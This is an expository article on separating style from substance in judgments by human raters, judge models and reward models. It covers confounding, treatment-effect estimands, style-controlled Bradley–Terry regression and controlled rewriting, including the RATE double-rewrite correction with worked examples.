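# Separating style from substance in evaluator judgments: controlled rewriting, factorial designs and regression controls

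## What it means to separate style from substance in a judgment

Separating style from substance in a judgment means working out how much of a verdict on an answer comes from what the answer claims and how much from the way it presents those claims. This became a technical question because AI developers now depend on very large numbers of such verdicts. Unlike a multiple-choice test, a request to explain a clause in a lease has no answer key, so a person or a model has to read the answer and decide how good it is.

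An evaluator is the person or model that makes the judgment. Human evaluators may be paid annotators, subject experts, or members of the public who vote on a website. A judge model is a language model that a developer prompts to score an answer or to choose the better of two. A reward model also returns a score, but developers train it on a large dataset of past preferences until it gives higher scores to the kind of answer that was preferred.

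A verdict can be a single score or a pairwise vote. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write the score as R(x, y), a function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number for the quality of the response. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that collects pairwise votes, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, imitates this with a judge model in place of the user. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer 805 instructions, and the judge model gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

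These verdicts are used to rank models, and a small change of presentation can move a ranking a long way. Dubois and colleagues prompted a model to be as concise as it could while still giving the necessary information, then prompted the same model to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Verdicts are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model so that its answers earn high scores from a reward model, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that this greatly amplifies a slight lean towards length in the preference data. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes the appeal of using judge models to check whether code is correct when unit tests are missing or incomplete, but a judge model that gave credit for tidy comments would let broken code through.

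*Style Outweighs Substance* compared judge models' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation, which is a direct reason to worry that the verdicts don't track the qualities they are meant to measure. But the AlpacaEval result above is harder to interpret than it looks, because the verbose answers may well have contained more information as well as more words. We can't determine from the two win rates which of these the judge model was responding to.

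### Where style stops

Substance is what an answer claims, including whether the claims are correct and whether anything important is missing. Style is how the answer presents them, through its length, layout, tone, wording, and decorative citations. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), which tests whether language models can pick up the style of a sentence, uses the same broad contrast between "how" and "what" and notes that the two are difficult to separate cleanly. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of programs that rewrite text in another style, says that the field has no stable definition of style and that most of the work assumes any content can appear in any style. Sentiment is a counterexample, because rewriting a glowing film review as a scathing one changes what the review claims about the film.

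*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the contrast a formal shape. Let T be an edit that preserves an answer's factual content and logical structure, and let s be the judge's score. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

so any systematic difference between the two sides counts as bias. The definition is clear, but it puts all the difficulty into the condition on T. Putting a heading in bold plainly meets the condition. Plenty of edits that look just as superficial do not.

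If an answer explains compound interest with a formula, adding a worked example with £1,000 at 5% makes it longer, which seems like a change in style, but also adds substance. A reader who could not follow the formula may follow the example, and the example makes a numerical claim that could be wrong. Style and substance usually overlap like this. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) observes that more informative answers are usually longer. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners phrase things, the same overlap occurs with requests, because the supporting moves that make a request more appropriate, such as giving a reason, also add words.

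Hedges are hard to classify as style or substance because they change both the tone of a claim and what it asserts. "This tablet is safe with alcohol" is a stronger claim than "this tablet is probably safe with alcohol", and if the evidence is thin, the hedged sentence is more accurate. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work in which judge models marked down expressions of uncertainty and human readers did not. Whether this is style bias depends on whether the uncertainty was warranted in each case. A judge that penalises a needless "probably" in a statement about the boiling point of water is arguably assessing substance.

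So the boundary is partly a choice, and a test of style is only as clear as its author's statement of which claims have to survive the edit. (Whether a preference for good presentation is a bias at all is a further question.)

### Why ordinary data mislead

Comparing a judge's verdicts on long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length if the long answers are more often correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers and 50% of the short ones are correct, the judge will accept 76% of the long answers and 55% of the short ones.

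| | Correct answers | Accepted because correct | Accepted although wrong | Total acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0.2 × 20% = 4% | 76% |
| Short | 50% | 0.5 × 90% = 45% | 0.5 × 20% = 10% | 55% |

The judge accepts long answers 21 percentage points more often than short ones, but length causes none of this gap. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, a difference of 70 points, and long answers are correct 30 points more often. Together, these two differences produce the whole gap (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). A larger sample would only estimate the same misleading gap more precisely.

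Comparing overall acceptance rates can also hide a real preference for length. A judge might accept 97% of correct and 27% of wrong answers when they are long, but 90% and 20% when they are short, a 7-point preference for length whether the answer is correct or wrong. If half of the long answers and 60% of the short ones are correct, it accepts 62% of each, so the comparison shows no gap.

Reber and colleagues call the simple comparison of averages the naive method and illustrate its flaw with sentiment. If the negative texts in a dataset have more typos and sloppier formatting, the difference between the average scores of positive and negative texts includes the effect of these differences. One could therefore measure a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model is insensitive to it.

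In these cases, a simple comparison is distorted by a confounder, something that influences both the feature under study and the judgment. In the 21-point example, correctness is a confounder if, say, a correct solution takes more lines to set out than a guess. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from medicine. A program learns to predict diagnoses from patient records at several hospitals, which differ both in their house style and in how common the condition is among their patients. The program learns to treat formatting markers as a sign of disease, so its accuracy falls at a new hospital where the formatting carries no such information.

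One partial remedy is to check whether an evaluator responds to length more strongly than a trusted evaluator does. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates this on simulated data with a built-in length effect. Length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model scores, and the gap between model and human scores grew by 0.23 scale points for each standard deviation of length. Using the gap removes whatever part of the correlation the human raters share. But the gap measures bias only on the strong assumption that the human raters have no preference for length themselves.

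Confusing a mediator with a confounder leads to the wrong correction. A mediator lies on the causal path from a cause to the judgment. Suppose we want to know how good a model is, and the model tends to write at length. Which model wrote the answer affects its length, and length affects the vote. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat length as a mediator, and distinguish the direct effect of the model's quality from the indirect effect through length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, call length a confounder in nearly the same setting, and concede that the label is partly a matter of interpretation. "Mediator" seems the better word here, since the length of an answer cannot influence which model wrote it, as a confounder would.

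Correctness and completeness can also be mediators. When a writer lengthens an answer by adding a missing step, the evaluator prefers the longer answer because it is more complete. Researchers should let completeness vary if they want the total effect of writing more, but hold it constant if they want to know whether the evaluator prefers length itself.

### Potential outcomes and the treatment effect

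The standard way to state precisely what the naive method misses comes from statistics and uses potential outcomes. For each prompt X, imagine two versions of one answer: Y(1), which has the feature, and Y(0), which lacks it and is otherwise identical. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the average difference between the scores that the evaluator gives them:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

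The two versions are a counterfactual pair, but a dataset normally contains only one of them. In medicine, the missing version can never be observed, because a patient either took the drug or did not. With text, a researcher can write the missing version and show it to the evaluator, but it must differ from the original only in the chosen feature. Language models tend to introduce other changes when they rewrite text. Reber and colleagues devised a correction for this that compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite.

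The average can also run over only some of the answers. Statisticians call the average for the answers that already have the feature the effect on the treated (ATT), and the average for those that lack it the effect on the untreated (ATU):

ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

Here W records whether the original answer had the feature. Estimating the ATT involves removing the feature from answers that had it, and estimating the ATU involves adding it to answers that lacked it, in each case measuring how the evaluator's judgment changes.

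The effect of headings on answers that have them (the ATT) need not match the effect on answers that lack them (the ATU), because writers don't add headings at random. They put them on ten-step installation guides and leave them off one-line replies. Suppose removing the headings from the guides lowers the score by 2 points on average, while adding a heading to the short replies lowers it by half a point because it looks silly. The ATT is then 2 and the ATU is −0.5. If 30% of the answers have headings, the average effect across all answers (the ATE) is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is not the effect in either group. A developer deciding whether to make a model use headings everywhere needs the ATU, while one considering a ban on headings needs the ATT.

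*Demystifying causal inference estimands* (2024) uses a table of eight people to show how a confounder can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The treatment raises the outcome by an average of 8.75 for the four people who took it and would have raised it by 1.25 for the four who did not, so the overall average effect is 5. Directly comparing the two groups' average outcomes gives −1.25 because age is a confounder. Three of the four people who took the treatment were old, compared with one of the four who did not.

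### Changing the answer or adjusting the votes

One of three ways to measure these quantities is to change an answer's style while holding its substance fixed. Feder and colleagues call this an invariance test, because the verdict should stay the same when the edit doesn't affect the correct label. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 375 controlled pairs and found a style bias that could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullets and bold type. However, a judge can pass this test without assessing substance at all, for example by giving every answer seven out of ten.

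Researchers therefore also change the substance and hold the style fixed, for example by altering one date in a polished paragraph. Feder and colleagues call this a sensitivity test. It makes the smallest change that should flip the correct label, and a good evaluator should notice it. The invented judge in the table would show an effect of 70 points for correctness and none for length. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge a set of deliberately flawed answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* summarizes the bias they found in the models as a preference for eloquent answers over more accurate ones. A factorial design crosses both kinds of change, so it can also reveal an interaction, such as polish that makes an error harder to spot.

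The remaining option is to leave the answers alone and adjust existing votes statistically. This has the attraction of real prompts and real users in large numbers, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a single strength, β, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

If A and B have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. If A wins three of every four votes against B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the strengths differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If B has the same lead over C, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, and the model predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared them.

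Logistic regression estimates each model's strength from the votes. In Li and colleagues' setup, each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing.

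In this basic form, the regression has no term for style. Li and colleagues imagine a model A that writes correct code and factual answers but is terse, and a model B that is less often correct but writes long, flowery responses with attractive formatting. If users split their votes evenly, A and B get the same estimated strength, even though A won its votes on substance and B on style. Style control adds measured differences in length and formatting to the regression, so that part of the wins can be attributed to them. It adjusts only for features that have been measured. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question on which one model writes out its chain of thought. The working makes the answer longer and may also make it better, and a regression that includes only length cannot separate the two effects.

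## Making and checking two versions of the same answer

Editing an answer leaves most of its features unchanged, so researchers don't need a full list of the features that might matter, as they would for a regression. But changing one feature of a text tends to change others. Political scientists ran into this problem when they began using texts in experiments, well before judge models came into use.

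### Texts as treatments

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, studied which features of a politician's biography appeal to voters. They collected 1,246 biographies from Wikipedia and asked 1,886 voters to each rate up to four, assigned at random, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Biographies that mentioned military service tended to score well. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare two of the biographies, only one of which mentions military service. But the two also differ in education, marital status, family and length. Assigning texts to readers at random makes the groups of readers alike but doesn't remove these differences between the texts.

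Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, describe the underlying assumption with what they call a codebook function, g, which reduces a text to the feature under study. For a biography T, g(T) could be 1 if the candidate served in the military and 0 otherwise. To speak of "the effect of military service", a researcher has to assume that texts with the same value of g get the same response on average:

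if g(T) = g(T′), then E[Y(T)] = E[Y(T′)],

where Y is a reader's rating. Egami and colleagues show how easily this kind of assumption fails by imagining two biographies that both mention military service, one of which adds a dishonourable discharge. With AI answers, the equivalent would be two friendly answers, one of which is wrong.

Fong and Grimmer returned to the problem in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023). Rewording a text to change one feature may change another by accident, which they call aliasing. One of their examples is an experiment on whether appeals to ethnic identity get people to vote, in which the control text asked readers to recycle. Only the treatment text encouraged voting and mentioned the month of the election, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ethnic appeal. Of 29 survey experiments they found in two leading journals, 66% were open to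 aliasing, and 97% used a single text for each condition, so another text with the same feature might have had a different effect. They recommend writing many texts for each condition.

### Four ways to make the second version

A mechanical edit follows a fixed rule, so anyone can rerun it and get the same result. For example, a script can delete the asterisks and hash signs from an answer without changing any words. Mechanical edits can still lose information. If a script flattens a table of phone prices, readers may not be able to tell which price belongs to which phone. Inserting a reference is equally easy to automate, but it adds the claim that the source exists and supports the sentence.

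*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses fixed rules to change an answer's substance. One rule replaces the final number in a correct maths answer, and another turns == into != in a program. A verifier then confirms that the result is valid but wrong. These edits are minimal, but if the maths answer shows its working, the working still leads to the old number, so a judge could notice the mismatch without knowing which number is right.

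People can make edits that no fixed rule could. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, while leaving everything else alone. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text for every aspect, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the editor's goal. These edits change what a review claims, so they test sensitivity to substance, but the same procedure works for style.

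That 99% covers only the aspect that the editor meant to change. To make one review negative about noise, an editor replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant". The most common star rating fell from 3 to 1, but some of that fall may be due to removing the mention of the hotel. Editors with the same goal can also produce different edits. In 176 cases, two edits started from the same review with the same goal, and most of these pairs had ratings within one star of each other.

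Language models have largely taken over this work because they are much cheaper. Abraham and colleagues paid 25 cents per edit, while Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. A model can change the tone of a whole paragraph while keeping most of its content, but it sometimes changes the content too. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, the original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The model was supposed to make the sentiment positive, but it replaced the question with an explanation of what Task Rabbit is. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but the rewrite had changed more than the tone. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a model raise or lower one quality of an answer, such as its factuality, with minimal changes to the rest.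 They call the results approximations and note that other features may change too.

Generating a fresh answer from the original question plus a style instruction gives the weakest control, because the model, unlike a rewriter, doesn't work from the first answer. It can pick other facts, leave out a warning or reach the opposite conclusion. Its choice of facts can also vary systematically with the tone. Imai and Nakamura point out that language models learn which features occur together in real texts, so an instruction that sets one feature may change others that usually accompany it. A cheerful answer about a medicine might mention fewer side effects, and averaging over thousands of cheerful answers would not remove that difference. Reber and colleagues object on similar grounds to a method that only adds "respond in a kind way" to the prompt.

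Fresh answers are suitable for measuring the total effect of a style instruction, including any changes of fact that come with the change in style. This is the relevant effect for a developer who is thinking of adding "be friendly" to a chatbot's hidden instructions, because the chatbot's answers will include both kinds of change. The large swing in AlpacaEval win rates between concise and detailed answers was a total effect.

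Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change a model's internal activity while it writes new text. They use a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into many separate features, and turn one feature up or down. This gives finer control than a prompt, but changing one feature usually disturbs related ones, so they call the texts "quasi-counterfactuals" and adjust for the related features statistically afterwards.

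### Wording the instruction

A rewriting instruction should name the target feature, list what has to stay the same and limit the length. Reber and colleagues used a basic template that covers the first two: "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", where {W} stands for the feature. When they tried it, the rewriter often answered text that was itself a question, so they added a sentence telling it not to.

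The feature being changed doesn't apply to some texts. For example, a reply asking whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square has no clear sentiment, and after two rewrites it asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues checked for such cases by hand and dropped datasets in which the feature was often meaningless.

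The wording of the rewriting instruction also determines what the experiment measures. Reber and colleagues contrast an instruction to make a response "more helpful" with one that also asks for additional relevant information. An experiment that uses the second instruction measures the effect of adding information, whatever the researcher calls the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate prompt for each of five features. The prompts for length and structure tell the rewriter to change nothing else, but those for jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) don't. The vagueness prompt asks for a wider range of points with too little detail about each, which changes what the answer claims.

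Telling a model to change nothing else is also not enough. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with a pair of answers about exercise. The short one lists three benefits, and the long one adds jogging, cycling, "at least 30 minutes daily" and a fall in cortisol. In a sense, a model can't lengthen an answer and change nothing else, because the extra words have to say something. It would be better to specify what those words may do, such as repeat a point already made.

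Rewriting instructions designed for other purposes can be unsuitable for testing style. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reproduces a template for turning the worse of two responses into the better one, with an instruction to "positively change the semantic meaning" along a given attribute. This is a reasonable way to search for edits that flip a verdict, but it cannot isolate the effect of style because it changes the substance too.

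### One answer from start to finish

Suppose a user asks whether to keep bread in the fridge, and the answer is:

> No. Bread goes stale mainly because its starch recrystallises, and this happens faster in a fridge than at room temperature. Freezing almost stops it, so it's better to freeze what you won't eat within two days.

We want to know whether a judge model prefers a friendly tone. A first instruction, "make this friendlier, but change nothing else", might produce:

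> Great question! Keep it out of the fridge, where it goes stale faster than it does on the counter. That's the starch recrystallising! Freezing stops it, so pop any spare bread in the freezer, and a quick toast will freshen it right up.

The rewrite seems to give the same answer in a more cheerful tone. To check that the content is the same, we split the original into separate claims and look for each one in the rewrite. Then we split the rewrite into claims and look for each one in the original, to catch additions.

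| Claim | In the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Don't keep bread in the fridge | Kept |
| Recrystallising starch is the main cause of staling | Changed: "mainly" has gone |
| Bread goes stale faster in a fridge than at room temperature | Kept |
| Freezing almost stops it | Changed: "almost" has gone |
| Freeze what you won't eat within two days | Changed: no time limit |
| Toasting freshens stale bread | Added |

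The rewrite is also 43 words long instead of 33, and it praises the user. If a judge preferred it, we couldn't tell whether the tone, the tip about toast or the compliment was responsible. A fuller instruction would be:

> Rewrite this answer in a warm, friendly tone. Keep every claim, number, recommendation and hedge. Don't add facts, examples or praise for the user. Keep the order and layout, and stay within 10% of the original word count.

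And the rewriter might return:

> Best not! Bread goes stale mainly because its starch recrystallises, and sadly that happens faster in a fridge than at room temperature. Freezing almost stops it, so do freeze whatever you won't eat within two days!

The next step is a manipulation check, which tests whether the target feature changed. People who haven't seen the instruction each rate the friendliness of one version, say from 1 to 7. If the averages are 3.1 and 5.2, the edit worked. If they are 3.1 and 3.3, we can learn very little from a judge's indifference between the versions. The same people can rate how confident and how expert the answer sounds, in case the exclamation marks have changed those impressions too. Feldman and colleagues likewise measure how strongly the feature appears as the model writes, instead of assuming that a stronger push gives a stronger feature. But their measure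 comes from the model's internal activity, so it can't replace a check with readers.

The check matters most when the edit removes a feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two judge models score the quality of rewrites out of 10. Simple rewrites that added a feature averaged about 9.4 with both judges, while those that removed one averaged 8.0 and 8.4. These scores are only a rough guide, since the judges disagreed on random edits in the removal task, giving them 1.8 and 4.2.

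Raters then read both versions, without knowing which is the original or what the rewriter was trying to change, and judge whether a reader would learn the same things from each. In our example, several might object that "Best not!" sounds like mild advice, when the original answer was no. The claim-by-claim check could easily miss that difference. Changing the opening to "No, sorry!" fixes it and keeps the answer at 36 words, just inside the limit.

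Asking raters which version they prefer does not test whether the two versions have the same content. A rater may prefer one version because the rewriter added a fact, or call a tie because a changed fact seemed unimportant. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human preferences for each of 100 pairs per feature, with ties allowed, but they did so to compare people's preferences with the models'.

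Including some pairs with a deliberate change of fact helps test whether raters are reading closely enough to notice. Even careful raters can't show from a sample that every pair is clean. If 3% of all pairs were flawed, a random sample of 100 would contain no flawed pair about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result on 100 pairs is therefore still compatible with a few flawed pairs in every hundred, and the effect of any remaining flawed pairs needs a separate correction.

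Finally, the judge sees each pair in both orders, because it may favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose that, out of 100 such pairs, the judge picks the friendly version in both orders for 40, the plain version in both orders for 20, and whichever comes first for the other 40. The friendly version would then win 80% of the time if it always came first and 40% if it always came second. The average, 60%, is the better estimate of the preference for friendliness. Throwing out the 40 inconsistent pairs would raise it to 67% (40 of 60), because it would remove the cases in which the judge had no firm preference about tone. Human raters would remember a pair they had just seen, so it is better to give each order to different people. Order doesn't affect a reward model that scores one answer at a time.

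One pair shows only how the judge reacts to this friendly wording, and the judge may be reacting only to the exclamation marks. Fong and Grimmer's advice to use many texts per condition applies here, so the experiment needs many answers, preferably with several friendly versions of each.

### Who should do the rewriting

A judge model may favour text from its own family of models. If a person wrote the bread answer and GPT-4o both rewrote it and judged the pair, the friendly version could win because it has GPT-4o's phrasing, not because it is friendly. The simplest precaution is to use a rewriter from a different family than any of the judges. When the judges come from every major family, a researcher can use two or three rewriters and check whether the effect is the same size with each.

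Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write all the original answers and rewrites, and as one of their three judge models. Since GPT-4o wrote both versions in every pair, a general preference for its own text should favour neither. This doesn't remove the problem completely, because GPT-4o has its own way of writing jargon or sounding friendly, which a GPT-4o judge may especially favour.

The model that checks the facts should also be different from the rewriter and the judge. If a rewriter drops "almost" because it treats "almost stops" and "stops" as the same claim, it will probably miss the change when it checks its own work.

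### Editing one side of a real pair, or both

So far the judge has compared two versions of one answer, which tests for a preference when everything else is equal. Real contests are between different answers. Take a prompt with two answers, A and B, where A usually wins. We can make only B friendlier and measure how often it now beats A, to see whether tone can change the outcome. We can also make both friendlier, to see whether A still wins when neither has an advantage in tone.

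The Bradley–Terry model shows how the results relate. Let A be stronger than B by d, let friendliness add δ to an answer's strength, and write σ(z) for the chance that an answer with a lead of z wins. A's chance of winning is:

- σ(d) with no edits
- σ(d − δ) if only B becomes friendlier
- σ(d + δ − δ) = σ(d) if both do.

If A initially wins 75% of the time (d = 1.1) and δ is 0.5, making B friendlier lowers A's share to about 65%. If A starts at 95% (d = 3), the same edit lowers it only to 92%. The judge's preference for friendliness is the same in both cases, so the effect of editing one answer depends heavily on how evenly matched the two were. Making both answers friendlier should not change A's share in this simple model. If it does, friendliness must help one answer more than the other, perhaps because it suits advice about bread better than a list of ingredients.

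Editing only one version also puts the rewriter's writing habits in that version alone, so a judge that favors the rewriter's prose will seem to favor the feature being tested. Editing both versions spreads those habits more evenly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use one-sided edits to make training data. They take real pairs in which neither answer has a given feature, such as jargon, and add it to the answer that people rejected. From such pairs, a reward model can learn that jargon doesn't make a worse answer better. It could also learn to penalise jargon itself, because the jargon in these pairs is always in the rejected answer.

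## Unwanted changes in rewrites and the double-rewrite correction

A language model that changes one feature of an answer usually tidies the rest too. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten a film review, it also removed stray HTML tags. When they had it lengthen the question "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?", it wrote out both abbreviations. An evaluator that favors tidy text may prefer the rewrite regardless of which feature the researcher meant to change. A researcher who compares the rewrite with the original would then attribute the effect of the tidying to that feature.

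These off-target changes push the estimate up or down depending on whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature. Suppose the feature changes a score by τ and tidying raises it by b. If an answer lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it, and the rewrite scores τ + b higher than the original. If an answer has the feature, the rewriter removes it, and the original scores τ − b higher than the rewrite. A feature with no effect would therefore look helpful in answers that lacked it and harmful in answers that had it. The two errors cancel in the overall average if both groups are the same size and equally untidy, but that is unlikely. For example, if a dataset's long answers are careful essays and its short ones are hasty replies, tidying would help the short ones more.

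Reber and colleagues' solution, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), rewrites every answer twice. If an answer has the feature, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back. The method compares the evaluator's scores for these two rewrites and leaves out the original. Since the rewriter has tidied both texts, the tidying should no longer favour either of them. The idea began when a colleague, Nikolaos Ignatiadis, suggested rewriting the rewrites to check whether they were perfect counterfactuals. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the same protocol to make the pairs for their five features.

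### From the naive estimate to the double rewrite

As before, R(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, and W is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that sets W to w.

The naive estimate is the average score of the n₁ answers that have the feature minus the average score of the n₀ answers that lack it:

τ_naive = (1/n₁) Σ_{W=1} R(x, y) − (1/n₀) Σ_{W=0} R(x, y).

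The single-rewrite method compares each answer with its own rewrite:

- R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the answer has the feature
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) if it lacks the feature.

The double-rewrite method replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

- R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the answer has the feature
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it lacks the feature.

The whole procedure is as follows:

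1. Label each answer as having or lacking the feature, by hand or with a classifier.
2. Have the rewriter switch the feature to its opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have the same rewriter switch it back.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
5. Average the differences over the answers that originally had the feature, which gives the effect on the treated (ATT), and over those that lacked it, which gives the effect on the untreated (ATU).
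6. Combine the two in proportion to the size of the groups: ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₀ + n₁).

When a judge model compares answers in pairs, the researcher shows it both rewrites together and records how often it picks the one with the feature.

Suppose a text that has the feature also contains typos, and a reward model scores it −7.6. The rewriter removes the feature but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When the rewriter restores the feature, the score stays at −5.6. The single rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the reward model seems to penalize the feature. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because the reward model was penalizing the typos, not the feature.

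Real scores are less neat. Reber and colleagues publish eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, with scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model. We can use these scores to calculate the effect of greater length with each method.

| Topic of the answer | First edit | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect, single | Effect, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
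| Controls in shooter games | Lengthen | 0.11672 | 0.15462 | 0.14736 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| Solid-state drives | Lengthen | 0.13385 | 0.17354 | 0.16327 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Aluminium foil in the sun | Lengthen | 0.07861 | 0.09543 | 0.10411 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Industrialisation and communism | Lengthen | 0.10642 | 0.12827 | 0.12078 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Baseball and cricket | Shorten | 0.14019 | 0.13259 | 0.12511 | 0.008 | −0.007 |
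| Gravity | Shorten | 0.07939 | 0.07770 | 0.08309 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| The website Digg | Shorten | 0.13708 | 0.11329 | 0.10987 | 0.024 | −0.003 |
| Nuking a hurricane | Shorten | 0.13520 | 0.13426 | 0.13970 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The average effect of length is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are far too few to establish how length affects ArmoRM's scores, but Reber and colleagues also found large differences between the two methods on the full ELI5 data. The biggest corrections in the table are to short, untidy originals. The original on solid-state drives opens with "Pros for ssd's: -Smaller form factors available", and GPT-4o fixed the capitals and spacing in both rewrites.

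### Why the tidying should cancel

The proof that RATE works treats an answer as having three parts. W is the target feature. Z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic and the language. ξ is everything the rewriter may change by accident, such as grammar, punctuation and choice of words.

One assumption is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and whatever the text looked like before, the new ξ is a random draw from the same distribution. With GPT-4o, for instance, both versions come out in GPT-4o's usual prose. The other assumption is that ξ has an additive effect on the score:

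R(X, Y(W, Z, ξ)) = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_ξ(X, ξ).

This means correcting a comma changes the score by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one. The feature's effect can still depend on the topic, so a formal tone may help in a legal answer and hurt in a condolence message.

Take an answer that has the feature. Let ξ₁ be the accidental changes in the first rewrite, which removes the feature, and ξ₂ those in the second, which restores it. The expected difference between their scores is

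R_{W,Z}(x, 1, z) + E[R_ξ(x, ξ₂)] − R_{W,Z}(x, 0, z) − E[R_ξ(x, ξ₁)].

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, their expected contributions are equal and cancel. This leaves R_{W,Z}(x, 1, z) − R_{W,Z}(x, 0, z), the same difference that a perfect rewrite would produce, because a perfect rewrite would keep the original's ξ in both versions and its contribution would cancel too. The same argument applies to answers that lack the feature, so the estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are all unbiased. If the scores are bounded and the answers are independent draws from a population that contains answers with and without the feature, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

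The cancellation happens only on average. One rewrite may happen to be better phrased than the other, which is one reason the double-rewrite effects in the table range from −0.009 to 0.010. So the method needs many answers, and its result for a single answer means little.

If the effects are not additive, RATE's estimate can differ slightly from the average effect on the original answers. Suppose headings add 3 points to a text full of typos, because they make it easier to follow, but only 1 point to a clean text. RATE compares two clean versions, so its estimate is 1 point, even if many of the original answers have typos. This may still be the right number for a developer whose model never makes typos.

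### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built datasets in which it should be zero, or at least stay the same.

One test used a feature that should have no effect on a film review's score, which was whether the IMDB review starts with a vowel. Reviews that start with a vowel tended to have scrambled letters, such as "moive" for "movie". In one review, GPT-4o needed to change only the opening, but it also corrected the misspellings in the sentence it was editing and left those in the rest of the review. ArmoRM gave the original 0.05196, the rewrite 0.06177 and the rewrite of the rewrite 0.06195. Across the four published examples that start with a vowel, the single-rewrite effect averages −0.018 and the double-rewrite effect 0.0001. The correction made less difference for the seven published reviews that start with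 a consonant, and so have no scrambled letters, where the averages are 0.003 and 0.002.

Another test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a classifier that scores how positive a review is. The classifier is accurate enough that length should hardly affect its scores. Reber and colleagues built 11 samples of about 9,000 reviews each, ranging from one where half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one where every positive review was long and every negative one was short. If the classifier gave 1 to positive reviews and 0 to negative ones, the naive estimate of length's effect would rise from 0 to 1 across these samples, even though length had no effect on its scores. As the correlation between length and positivity grew, the naive estimate became large, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

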